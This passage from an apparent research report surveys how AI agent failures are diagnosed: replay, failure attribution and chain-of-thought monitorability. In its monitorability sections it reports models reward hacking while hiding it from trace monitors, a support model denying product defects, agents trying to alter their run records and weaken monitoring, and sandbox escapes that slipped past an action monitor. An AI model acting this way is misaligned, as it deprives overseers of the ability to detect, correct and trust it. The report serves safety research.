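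With a full record, an auditor can check a reasoning trace claim by claim. For each statement about an action, she looks for the matching tool call and compares the arguments. She then compares the result the tool returned with the one the trace reports, and checks whether later steps used the returned result. If the harness logs every call, the comparison shows that the airline agent's claim to have checked the rules was false. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated online shop that reported handling a customer's ticket although the email it had sent lacked required content.

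"So I must decline" can't match any event in the record, because it gives a reason. The record shows that "cancelled by: carrier" reached the model before it refused, but not why the entry made no difference. The model may have given it no weight, connected it to the wrong rule, or refused because of the line about high refunds. The record would look the same in all three cases, apart from any reasoning trace stored in it. Feature attribution addresses this gap more directly by estimating how much each entry affected the refusal.

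### Testing a suspected cause by replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log. Anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should rerun the agent with only that thing changed. Canale and Soulis do this in four steps:

1. They restore the simulated shop and the agent's conversation to the moment before the suspected step.
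2. They replace the agent's action at that step with a different one.
3. They let the same agent continue five times and count the successes.
4. They restore the same moment again, repeat the original action, and let the agent continue another five times.

The score, which they call causal repair, is

(1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

where t is the step, a_t is the original action, a′ is its replacement, k is the number of continuations (here five), and Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. The second term is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When the researchers repeated the original action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded although nothing had been repaired.

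For example, in the ticket with the incomplete email, the agent had to calculate a customer's compensation for late deliveries, pay it and send an email. The run took 44 steps and failed. Thirteen models each read it and proposed one replacement action. Nine rewrote the email at step 43. For seven of those nine, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five after the original email, for a score of +80 points. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none after the original action. Another changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, compared with two of five after the original refund.

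Correcting either an email at step 43 or a lookup at step 34 could therefore repair the same run, so there may be more than one correct answer to which step caused the failure. The scores for single runs are also rough. If three successes were distributed at random among ten continuations, all three would be in the repaired group one time in twelve.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tests a suspected step by having the agent decide again at that point, rather than by choosing a replacement for the step. Everything after the step also runs again, so redoing an early, irrelevant step can make it look important because the later step that mattered is redone too. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which redoing the decision still clearly changes the outcome.

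This rule can't divide responsibility between steps that cause a failure together. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. In a run that failed, redrawing the second step lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, a drop of 0.7. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which lowers the probability to 0.09, a drop of 0.91. The drops sum to 1.61, although redrawing everything lowers the probability by only 0.91. Shapley values would give each step half of 0.91, or 0.455. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 in an artificial test with the same total. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

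A replay can also mislead when the restored state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then ran a fixed policy from each one, without a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot didn't include the position in the random number stream that decided which calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the error. The divergences never changed the final result in this test, and nobody has measured how much they would matter with a language model choosing the actions.

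Shah notes that a language model on a company's servers can respond differently to the same input even at its most predictable setting, partly because the arithmetic varies with how many requests the server handles together. Researchers therefore need to run several continuations and should report how often each outcome occurred. They also need simulated tools, since an airline can't repeat a real refund to find out what would have happened.

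A replay can change what the agent reads as well as what it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which the same wrong claim was placed either in a model's own thoughts or in a message from a user, a tool or memory. Changing only the source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. Rerunning the airline agent with a different fare in the stored booking would be a similar test. Feature attribution makes the same kind of comparison, but for a single output rather than the outcome of a whole run.

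Even if a replay shows that searching the rules would have changed the airline agent's decision, it doesn't explain why the agent skipped the search.

### Job postings and airline agents

Chaduvula and colleagues compared workflow records with feature attribution. They conclude that records can reliably diagnose failures in agents' runs, but attribution can't. Their evidence comes from one experiment on text classification and another on agents.

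In the first experiment, a logistic regression on word frequencies and a small neural network classified online job postings as IT or non-IT. The researchers measured how consistently the attribution methods ranked words after small changes to the input. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for the logistic regression and 0.61 for the network. These figures don't show that the rankings are faithful, because a method that always returned the same list would score 1.

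In the second experiment, o4-mini attempted 50 customer-service tasks from TAU-bench Airline, and GPT-4.1 attempted 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 then read the record of each run, without being told whether it had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of problem:

- actions that didn't fit the goal
- departures from the plan
- invalid tool calls
- poor choices of tool
- losing track of the state of the task
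- failure to notice and recover from errors

For each kind, the researchers calculated two ratios:

prevalence ratio = P(flag | failure) / P(flag | success)

success ratio = P(success | flag) / P(success | no flag)

The first shows how much more common the flag is in failed runs. The second shows how the success rate of flagged runs compares with that of the rest. The strongest result on the airline tasks was for losing track of the state. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

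| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-tracking flag | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| No flag | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Total | 19 | 31 | 50 |

GPT-5 flagged state-tracking problems in 10 of 19 failures (52.6%) and 6 of 31 successes (19.4%), a prevalence ratio of 2.7. The success rate was 73.5% without the flag and 37.5% with it, a difference of 36 percentage points, or 49% in relative terms. The paper's abstract states that state-tracking problems reduce the probability of success by 49%. "Reduce" is too strong, because the researchers observed only a correlation.

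The counts also conflict with the paper's results table, which lists 22 failures and 28 successes. No whole number out of 22 gives 52.6%, while the percentages for all six problems fit 19 failures and 31 successes. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

With so few runs, chance is a serious concern. If state-tracking flags were unrelated to success, a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). A standard correction for the six problems the researchers looked at raises that figure to about 16%. Longer runs could also produce the pattern. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that a different agent's failed runs on the airline tasks tended to be longer, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to lose track of something.

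The AssistantBench results are weaker still, because only two runs succeeded. (The paper gives the accuracy as 17.39%, but 2 of 33 is 6.1%.) Chaduvula and colleagues call poor tool choice and departures from the plan "hard blockers", since no run flagged for either problem succeeded. But GPT-5 flagged only one run for departing from the plan. It flagged 15 for tool choice, and if the two successes were distributed at random, both would fall outside that group 29% of the time. It also flagged both successful runs for actions that didn't fit the goal, which raises doubts about that label. State tracking, the main finding on the airline tasks, had no clear relationship with success here.

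For the comparison with attribution, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict success on the airline tasks from the six labels, then applied SHAP to it. Actions that didn't fit the goal had the highest average score (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and invalid tool calls (0.415). Part of this ranking reflects how common each flag was. For a linear model with yes-or-no inputs, the average size of a SHAP score is

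|w| × 2p(1 − p)

where w is the weight the model gives the label and p is the share of runs with the flag. GPT-5 flagged 25 runs for actions that didn't fit the goal and 16 for state tracking. If the researchers averaged over all 50 runs, the weights were about 0.95 and 0.97, so state tracking had slightly more influence per flag.

The larger problem is that the researchers applied SHAP only to this small prediction model, not to o4-mini or GPT-4.1. SHAP couldn't have identified the booking entry behind a bad decision, because the prediction model's only inputs were GPT-5's six labels. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether attribution can help explain what an agent did. It also doesn't test whether the labels identify the causes of failures, since nobody compared them with known causes or replayed a run with the problem corrected. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their results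 are mostly correlations and that GPT-5's judgements are subjective.

Their more general argument, that scores for the inputs to one output cover only part of an agent's run, doesn't depend on these statistics. In the refund case, an attribution method can score the booking entries and the passenger's message, but not the rules that the agent never retrieved. The record shows no search for those rules. Their recommendation to package each explanation with its evidence and the results of checks, including replays, is also sensible. Given the state-tracking result, a reasonable replay to try would be correcting the agent's mistaken belief about the booking and seeing whether the agent then succeeds.

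### Finding the step that went wrong

Replaying every step of every failed run takes a lot of computation, so many researchers instead have a language model read the record and name the step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, ran the first large test of this on Who&When, a set of 184 failures involving several agents working together. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and look for the earliest one. Their best results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step.

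Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of Who&When, split into runs averaging 9 steps and runs averaging 29.

| Study | Conditions | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
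| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, full record and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, shorter runs, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, longer runs, Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% |

Some of these differences amount to only a few runs. Adding replay to the full record raised the number of correct steps from 67 to 73 out of 220. Zheng's percentages correspond to 33 of 63 shorter runs and 11 of 28 longer ones.

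The labels are also uncertain. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their answers. For *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In some runs, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own decisive error. In one run, a supervising agent told another to click a control that didn't exist, and the second agent clicked something unrelated, so both were at fault. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

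Researchers also disagree about which agent to blame for a failed run. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a fact-checking agent misses it two steps later. Under Zhang's definition, the first agent is at fault, because correcting the invention would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. A method could therefore score well on a test that uses one definition and badly on a test that uses the other, even if it reads the records equally well in both.

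Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures on TAU-bench's airline and shop tasks, looking for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 cases, or 11%. The share was nearly 40% on the airline tasks but about 2% on the shop tasks. In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible. The airline agent's refusal is one such failure, because the airline can still pay the refund.

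For these cases, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. A rule that always picks the last step, regardless of content, was therefore right 67 to 96% of the time. The rule did little better than guessing on failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best such rule.

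Testing repairs avoids the need for labels. DoVer has a language model suggest what went wrong, edits the agents' plan or instructions accordingly, and reruns the agents from that point. This turned 18 to 28% of failed attempts into successes on two sets of general tasks, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems, though some of those attempts might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis, who control for second tries, tested 13 recent models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

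They also had some of the models monitor the same runs live, with one chance to intervene and no information about how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 points when it diagnosed the failures afterwards but only +30.6 when it monitored the runs live. It tended to intervene early by having the agent read something, and the agent could still make its mistake later.

A model's activations can add information to the text of a record. Naagarajan and Streif calculated how far an agent's activations in each run were from those in successful runs. In random pairs of one failed and one successful run, this distance was larger for the failed run 79% of the time. A similar measure based on the text of the run got 55%, where guessing would get 50%. The activations helped detect failed runs but didn't explain why they failed.

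Zheng and colleagues instead studied the activations of the model that reads the record. A probe trained on activations from Qwen 7B, a small open model, found the labelled step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. They conclude that the model "knows but won't say" which step failed. That conclusion is too strong, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the model answered without them. The probe may also have learned where labelled steps tend to occur, and the researchers don't compare it with a rule based only on position.

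### Pipelines built from inspectable steps

Developers can divide the work into steps whose results people can inspect, instead of reconstructing a decision afterwards. Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, built three such pipelines. Two use game theory. In the simpler of these, GPT-5 lists each player's strategies and estimates the payoffs. Ordinary code then finds the equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

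The third pipeline follows Frederic Vester's sensitivity model, a method for analysing how the factors in a complex system affect one another:

1. GPT-5 turns the user's description into a goal, boundaries and a list of stakeholders.
2. It proposes factors from each stakeholder's point of view and merges duplicates.
3. It scores how strongly each factor affects every other one, from 0 to 3, and in which direction.
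4. Ordinary code adds up the scores, gives each factor one of four roles and finds feedback loops.
5. GPT-5 interprets the results and recommends what to do.

Anyone can check step 4 by hand. Code adds up the influence a factor has on others (its active sum) and the influence others have on it (its passive sum). A factor with an above-average active sum and a passive sum no higher than average is "active", meaning it drives the system. If neither sum is above average, the factor is "buffering".

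The influence scores are much harder to check. Suppose the average active sum across 20 factors is 20, and fuel prices are active because they have an active sum of 21 and a low passive sum. If GPT-5 had scored one of their effects as 1 instead of 3, their active sum would be 19, below the new average of 19.9, and they would be buffering. A reader can see the 3 and trace its consequences, but the pipeline doesn't show how GPT-5 arrived at it. GPT-5 could write a justification for each score, but that would be another reasoning trace, with the same doubts about its faithfulness. Pehlke and Jansen say they don't aim to make the model's internal computation transparent.

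They ran this pipeline 100 times on a study of clothing shipments from Shanghai to the Nordic countries and compared the results with an analysis by human experts. On average, it found 55.5% of the experts' 26 factors, with matches determined by an automatic measure of how similar the descriptions were. It assigned matched factors the same role as the experts did 57% of the time. Another version of GPT-5 graded the analyses and gave them an average of 93 out of 100, the same as the experts' analysis. The grade shows that the analyses were well formed and that a related model rated them highly, which is closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

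Such a pipeline still has an advantage over an ordinary reasoning trace. The code calculates the roles from the scores alone, so the scores determine the roles, and a user who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate. This guarantee does not extend to step 5, where GPT-5 receives the user's original description as well as the results. It could base its recommendation on the description and cite the results as support. Rerunning that step with altered results would test this.

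The airline could divide its refund decisions in the same way. A model would read the booking and fill in two fields, the fare type and who cancelled. Ordinary code would apply the refund rule, and a model would write the reply. If the code received "cancelled by: passenger" for a flight that the airline had cancelled, the record would show that the first step had failed. It would not show why the model misread the entry, but that question now involves only one short input and one output, the conditions feature attribution was designed for.

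## How training and capability change what traces reveal

The airline might also want to catch a wrongful refusal before the passenger reads it. A second model, called a monitor, could read what the agent writes and alert staff when something looks wrong. The agent's text would need to show only enough to identify what the agent is doing or is about to do, not everything that caused the refusal.

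### Monitorability and faithfulness

Researchers call this property monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.)

A trace can support monitoring without being faithful. If the line "refunds are too high this month" changed the decision and the trace mentions only the fare, the trace is incomplete, but a monitor can still predict a refusal from the words "so I must decline". A trace could also record every influence but in a shorthand that no monitor can read. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the trace lacks the necessary information, the trace contains it in a form that is hard to follow, or the monitor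 reads it and still makes the wrong prediction. A hint test checks for one omitted influence, so a model can do badly on it and still be fairly easy to monitor.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score a model by how well a monitor does when it reads the model's traces:

score = TPR × TNR

The score is TPR, the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, multiplied by TNR, the share of good runs that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of bad runs and leaves 90% of good runs unflagged scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. A better monitor can therefore raise the score even if the traces stay the same. Guan and colleagues found that monitors that read traces outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor.

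*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for using traces this way. The 41 researchers, from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, argue that a system that reasons in human language gives observers a unique opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, as it does with every other known method of oversight, so they recommend monitoring traces alongside other methods. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their own decisions affect it.

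### Solving problems without writing

According to the serial-depth argument, a model has to write down intermediate results only when a problem needs too many dependent steps for a single forward pass. As models get better at solving problems without written steps, a monitor will find less of their reasoning in the trace.

AISI measured this by having models answer mathematics problems without any written working. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, who may be slowed by laborious arithmetic or a forgotten theorem. They don't show that Astra can complete a chain of reasoning nearly seven times as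 long as earlier models could.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

Here y₁ to y_T are the tokens of a text that the model didn't train on. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a trace.

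This is awkward for developers, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that the relationship is consistent enough that every leading laboratory should publish its own figures. Much of this evidence is correlational, and models with lower perplexity often also differ in size and training data. That matters little for forecasting monitorability, since developers usually improve all three together.

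A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which found that the model generally puts its reasoning into words but can suppress information when instructed to. They conclude that researchers should track how strongly models tend to remain monitorable, as well as whether they could avoid being monitorable.

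### Shaping the trace on request

A model that could control what its trace reveals would also be harder to monitor. Researchers call this ability controllability and estimate it by testing whether models follow instructions about their traces.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the trace. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Traces often included a statement that the model was failing to follow the instruction, yet the failure continued, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the low compliance. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

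Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning traces, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce this control. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold as the model trained on mathematics.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It also acknowledged that following an instruction is only a proxy for the real concern, which is that a model might have its own reason to mislead a monitor. Leaving out a motive might be easier or harder for such a model than obeying an arbitrary rule about its trace.

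Later results are less reassuring. METR (2026) reported in April that a modest amount of further training increased controllability by 5.9% on average, or 5.0% excluding one type of instruction that appeared in both of its sets of tests. METR did not show that this made the models harder to monitor. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability.

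The two OpenAI findings on reinforcement learning appear to conflict, but they may concern different training. The March result came from one small model and one subject, and the November result shows only that controllability can increase. Either way, developers can't count on reinforcement learning to keep controllability low.

AISI's December tests were consistent with the November study. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. All of these models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

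Models can also respond to observation without any such instruction. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. In 96% of runs in one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If models write differently when they suspect a test, monitorability scores from tests may not apply to everyday work.

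### Training that rewards how the trace looks

If a model in reinforcement learning loses reward when a monitor finds evidence of cheating in its trace, it can increase its reward equally by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about cheating.

Anwar and colleagues studied a small coding model that had learned the second response. In 86.3% of runs, it reward hacked by writing programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. A monitor that read its traces flagged 1.4% of these runs and 2.9% of the runs without a hack, so a flag was slight evidence that a run did not contain a hack.

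This model was an extreme case that researchers created deliberately. The effect can also be too small to detect. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some of its models' traces during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

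Even a reward for brevity can make a trace less informative. Developers want short traces because every token costs money, but a model may drop steps that it doesn't need and a monitor does. Anwar and colleagues trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to write shorter traces, then had another model rate each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the output) and legibility. They combined the ratings as

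monitorability = √(coverage × legibility)

On a set of hard science questions, the average rating fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48. The ratings measure how complete a trace looks to a reader, so they could miss an influence that was left out of the trace.

Avoiding all rewards on traces also has a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps instead of only good answers, might make models safer but may require training on the trace. Its issue brief leaves open the possibility that the safety gain would be worth some loss of monitorability.

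### Architectures that reason in activations

A developer can also let a model do more computation between tokens. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. This adds no parameters and allows longer chains of unwritten steps, as does feeding the last activation vector back in as input.

An article in The Information, cited by draganover, reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a written trace. Better pretraining has the same effect, so Astra's result on the mathematics problems doesn't show how much looping contributed.

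Astra's release started a public argument about how much of its reasoning people can read. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Pachocki also co-wrote the paper with Korbak that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin writes that under the European Union's code of practice, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

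### Tasks that still need written reasoning

Some evidence suggests that traces can remain useful. METR (2025) describes a Google DeepMind study by Emmons and colleagues, which found in three settings that traces were more faithful when the model needed them to complete the task. This helps explain why hint tests give low scores, since models can easily use most hints without writing anything down.

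Many harmful plans are long, and AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires extended reasoning. In another of its tests, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex sequences of actions.

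It did much worse with simple ones. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor saw the actions but not the traces, so this test shows how much such a monitor may miss. It doesn't show that the traces had become less informative.

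Traces have also remained informative in some real incidents. OpenAI reported that Astra's monitorability had fallen significantly and that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken monitoring of internal work. But the reasoning in these cases remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully manipulated it.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report on AISI's tests, concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI sees no sign that this will reverse by itself.

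### Training traces to be more informative

Training can make traces less informative, but it might also make them more informative. The obvious method is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which this brought limited and inconsistent gains. This method also requires someone to decide in advance what the monitor should look for.

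Their own method rewards a trace for predicting the output, whatever the output is. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and each pair earns

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

where x is the prompt, z_i is a trace, o_i is the output that followed it, |o_i| is the output's length in tokens, n is the number of traces, and π is the probability the model assigns. The first term measures how likely the output is after its own trace, and the second how likely it is on average after all the traces.

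Suppose the airline agent writes two traces, one followed by a refusal and the other by an approval. If the refusal has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other, its average probability is 0.5. If we treat the refusal as a single token, the reward is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If both traces contain only "I have considered the request", the refusal has a probability of 0.5 after either, and the reward is zero.

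Two further rules limit how the model can earn this reward. The first ignores differences among the traces that are already most informative, so training concentrates on the others. The second penalizes the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could invent a private code in which, say, an extra comma meant "refuse". Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

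The reward doesn't require a full account of causes. If the line "refunds are too high this month" made the agent give an identical refusal every time, the prompt alone would be enough to predict the output. Every trace would receive zero reward, so the agent would gain nothing by mentioning the line.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on the coding model and on a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and hide this in its traces. As a control, they trained copies of both models with a reward for longer traces.

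| Model | Runs with the bad behaviour | Share of these the monitor caught | Missed, as a share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, rewarded for length | 64.4% | 3.9% | 62% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Support, rewarded for length | 15.8% | 38.8% | 10% |
| Support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

The support figures cover only runs in which the product had a defect. The last column multiplies the rate of bad behaviour by the share of it that the monitor missed. Longer traces can't explain the coding result, because the control model's traces averaged 233 tokens and those of the model trained with the new method averaged 237. The support model rewarded for length made fewer false denials, but mainly because it refused to answer 67% of the time.

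The improvement came partly from runs in which the bad behaviour continued and the trace revealed it, and partly from runs in which the model wrote a different trace and then behaved differently. The second group accounted for most of the increase in correct programs, from 11.2% to 48.6%. Training had mainly led the model to write traces that it would have followed with correct code even before training.

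The method also undid part of the damage from the reward for brevity. On the science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% on a broader knowledge test and 24% on competition mathematics, where the reward for length was competitive with it. Anwar and colleagues say they recovered "most or all" of what had been lost, which overstates these last two results. That description is also hard to apply to the coding model, since the monitor still missed 63% of its remaining hacks.

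Their evidence on faithfulness is mixed. They cut traces short to see how much the outcome depended on them, and had another model judge whether the output matched the trace. Both measures rose for the coding and support models. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors predicted the answer better even though the traces had no more influence over it. The traces misled monitors less often because the intermediate reasoning contained fewer plans to comply that the model then didn't carry out.

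*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other training methods, including one that does reward the model according to a monitor's judgement. Scores generally improved, but by amounts that depended on the method, the model and the monitor. Neither study shows that the gains would persist in the most capable models. Anwar and colleagues name continued training, deliberate evasion and models becoming better at reasoning without traces as open problems.

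### What model-level methods can replace

Probes are the model-level method closest to routine use in monitoring. For the three sets of harmful requests, Anwar and colleagues compared a probe with a Qwen3.5-35B monitor that read the question and part of the trace. Both predicted whether the model's answer would be safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe answers and the accuracy on unsafe answers, so guessing gives 50%.

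| Requests | Monitor, before training | Probe, before training | Monitor, after training | Probe, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 74.1% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 73.6% |

The probe did better every time, by about 4 to 8 percentage points. For a known question with a yes-or-no answer, activations can therefore make up for some of what a trace leaves out. But the activations came from a model that was writing a trace, so the comparison doesn't show how well a probe would do if the model wrote no trace. A probe also has to learn from labelled examples, so it can detect only what someone trained it to detect, such as whether a refusal is likely. A person or model reading a trace can notice something nobody thought to look for, such as a remark that refunds are too high this month.

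Probes may also do worse on the models where they matter most. In earlier AISI research on models that deliberately underperform, deception probes initially did well where a monitor reading text struggled, but they got worse on larger models and harder tasks.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring, which now uses probes as its first layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Activations are used to help decide where to look, and the later layers do much of the work of finding out what happened.

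Other model-level methods can reveal more about a single case. Taylor, who also worked on AISI's December report, gave a personal assessment in 2026 that researchers can usually find a hidden goal planted in a model, by examining its internals or by other means, at least if the model is aware of the goal. A goal that nobody planted could be harder to find, and researchers would have no known answer to check their findings against. They could use models that describe activations in words to form hypotheses and attribution graphs to test them, though neither is fully reliable.

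Google DeepMind is preparing for the possibility that traces stop being monitorable. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), its researchers expect to rely next on AI control, safeguards designed to hold even if a model tries to get around them. These include monitoring what agents do, which would make the workflow record more important. AISI's sandbox test is a reason not to depend on that record alone.

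## Which explanation affected people, auditors and courts need

Monitors and probes can help the airline catch a wrongful refusal before sending it. Once the passenger has received a refusal, she needs an explanation to contest it, the airline's engineers need one to repair the agent, and a court or regulator may need one to decide who is responsible.

To contest the refusal, the passenger needs only the booking entry "cancelled by: carrier" and the airline's refund rule, which together show that the refusal was wrong. An account of how the model overlooked the entry would add little to her claim. If she suspects an improper influence, such as the note about frequent complaints, someone has to rerun the agent without the note, because neither the booking nor the rule shows whether the note affected the decision.

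The engineers need a cause they can change. The obvious repair is to require the agent to search the rules, and they can test this by replaying a sample of past refusals. They need the mechanistic finding only if the agent still refuses passengers whose flights the airline cancelled.

Responsibility depends mostly on what people did. Someone added the line "refunds are too high this month" to the agent's instructions, and someone decided how much to test the agent before it dealt with customers. A workflow record that includes the instructions shows that the line was there. A court would need the airline's emails and edit history to learn who wrote and approved the line, because measurements of the model can't show that.

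### "Process" in the British guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about people. One part of it, *What goes into an explanation?*, divides explanations into two kinds. Process-based explanations show that an organisation followed good governance practices when it designed and used its system. Outcome-based explanations give the reasoning behind a particular result in plain language.

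A process-based explanation of the refund agent would cover how the airline tested it on cancelled flights, who approved its instructions and who reviews complaints. It could be written before any passenger asked for a refund. A reasoning trace is about one decision, so it would count as an outcome-based explanation, even though this report calls it process-level. So would the workflow record of one refusal, although many such records together could help show whether the airline's safeguards worked.

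The guidance also lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Data and responsibility explanations would help the passenger most. A data explanation shows what information the system used, so she can object if an entry was wrong or irrelevant, or if the system left out something that mattered. A responsibility explanation identifies whom she can ask for a human review. Auditors may need a different level of detail.

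For a rationale explanation, the ICO asks organisations to identify the features that significantly influenced an output. It also asks them to consider whether their explanation tools can accurately describe the system's logic. That is close to asking whether the explanations are faithful, though the guidance doesn't use the word.

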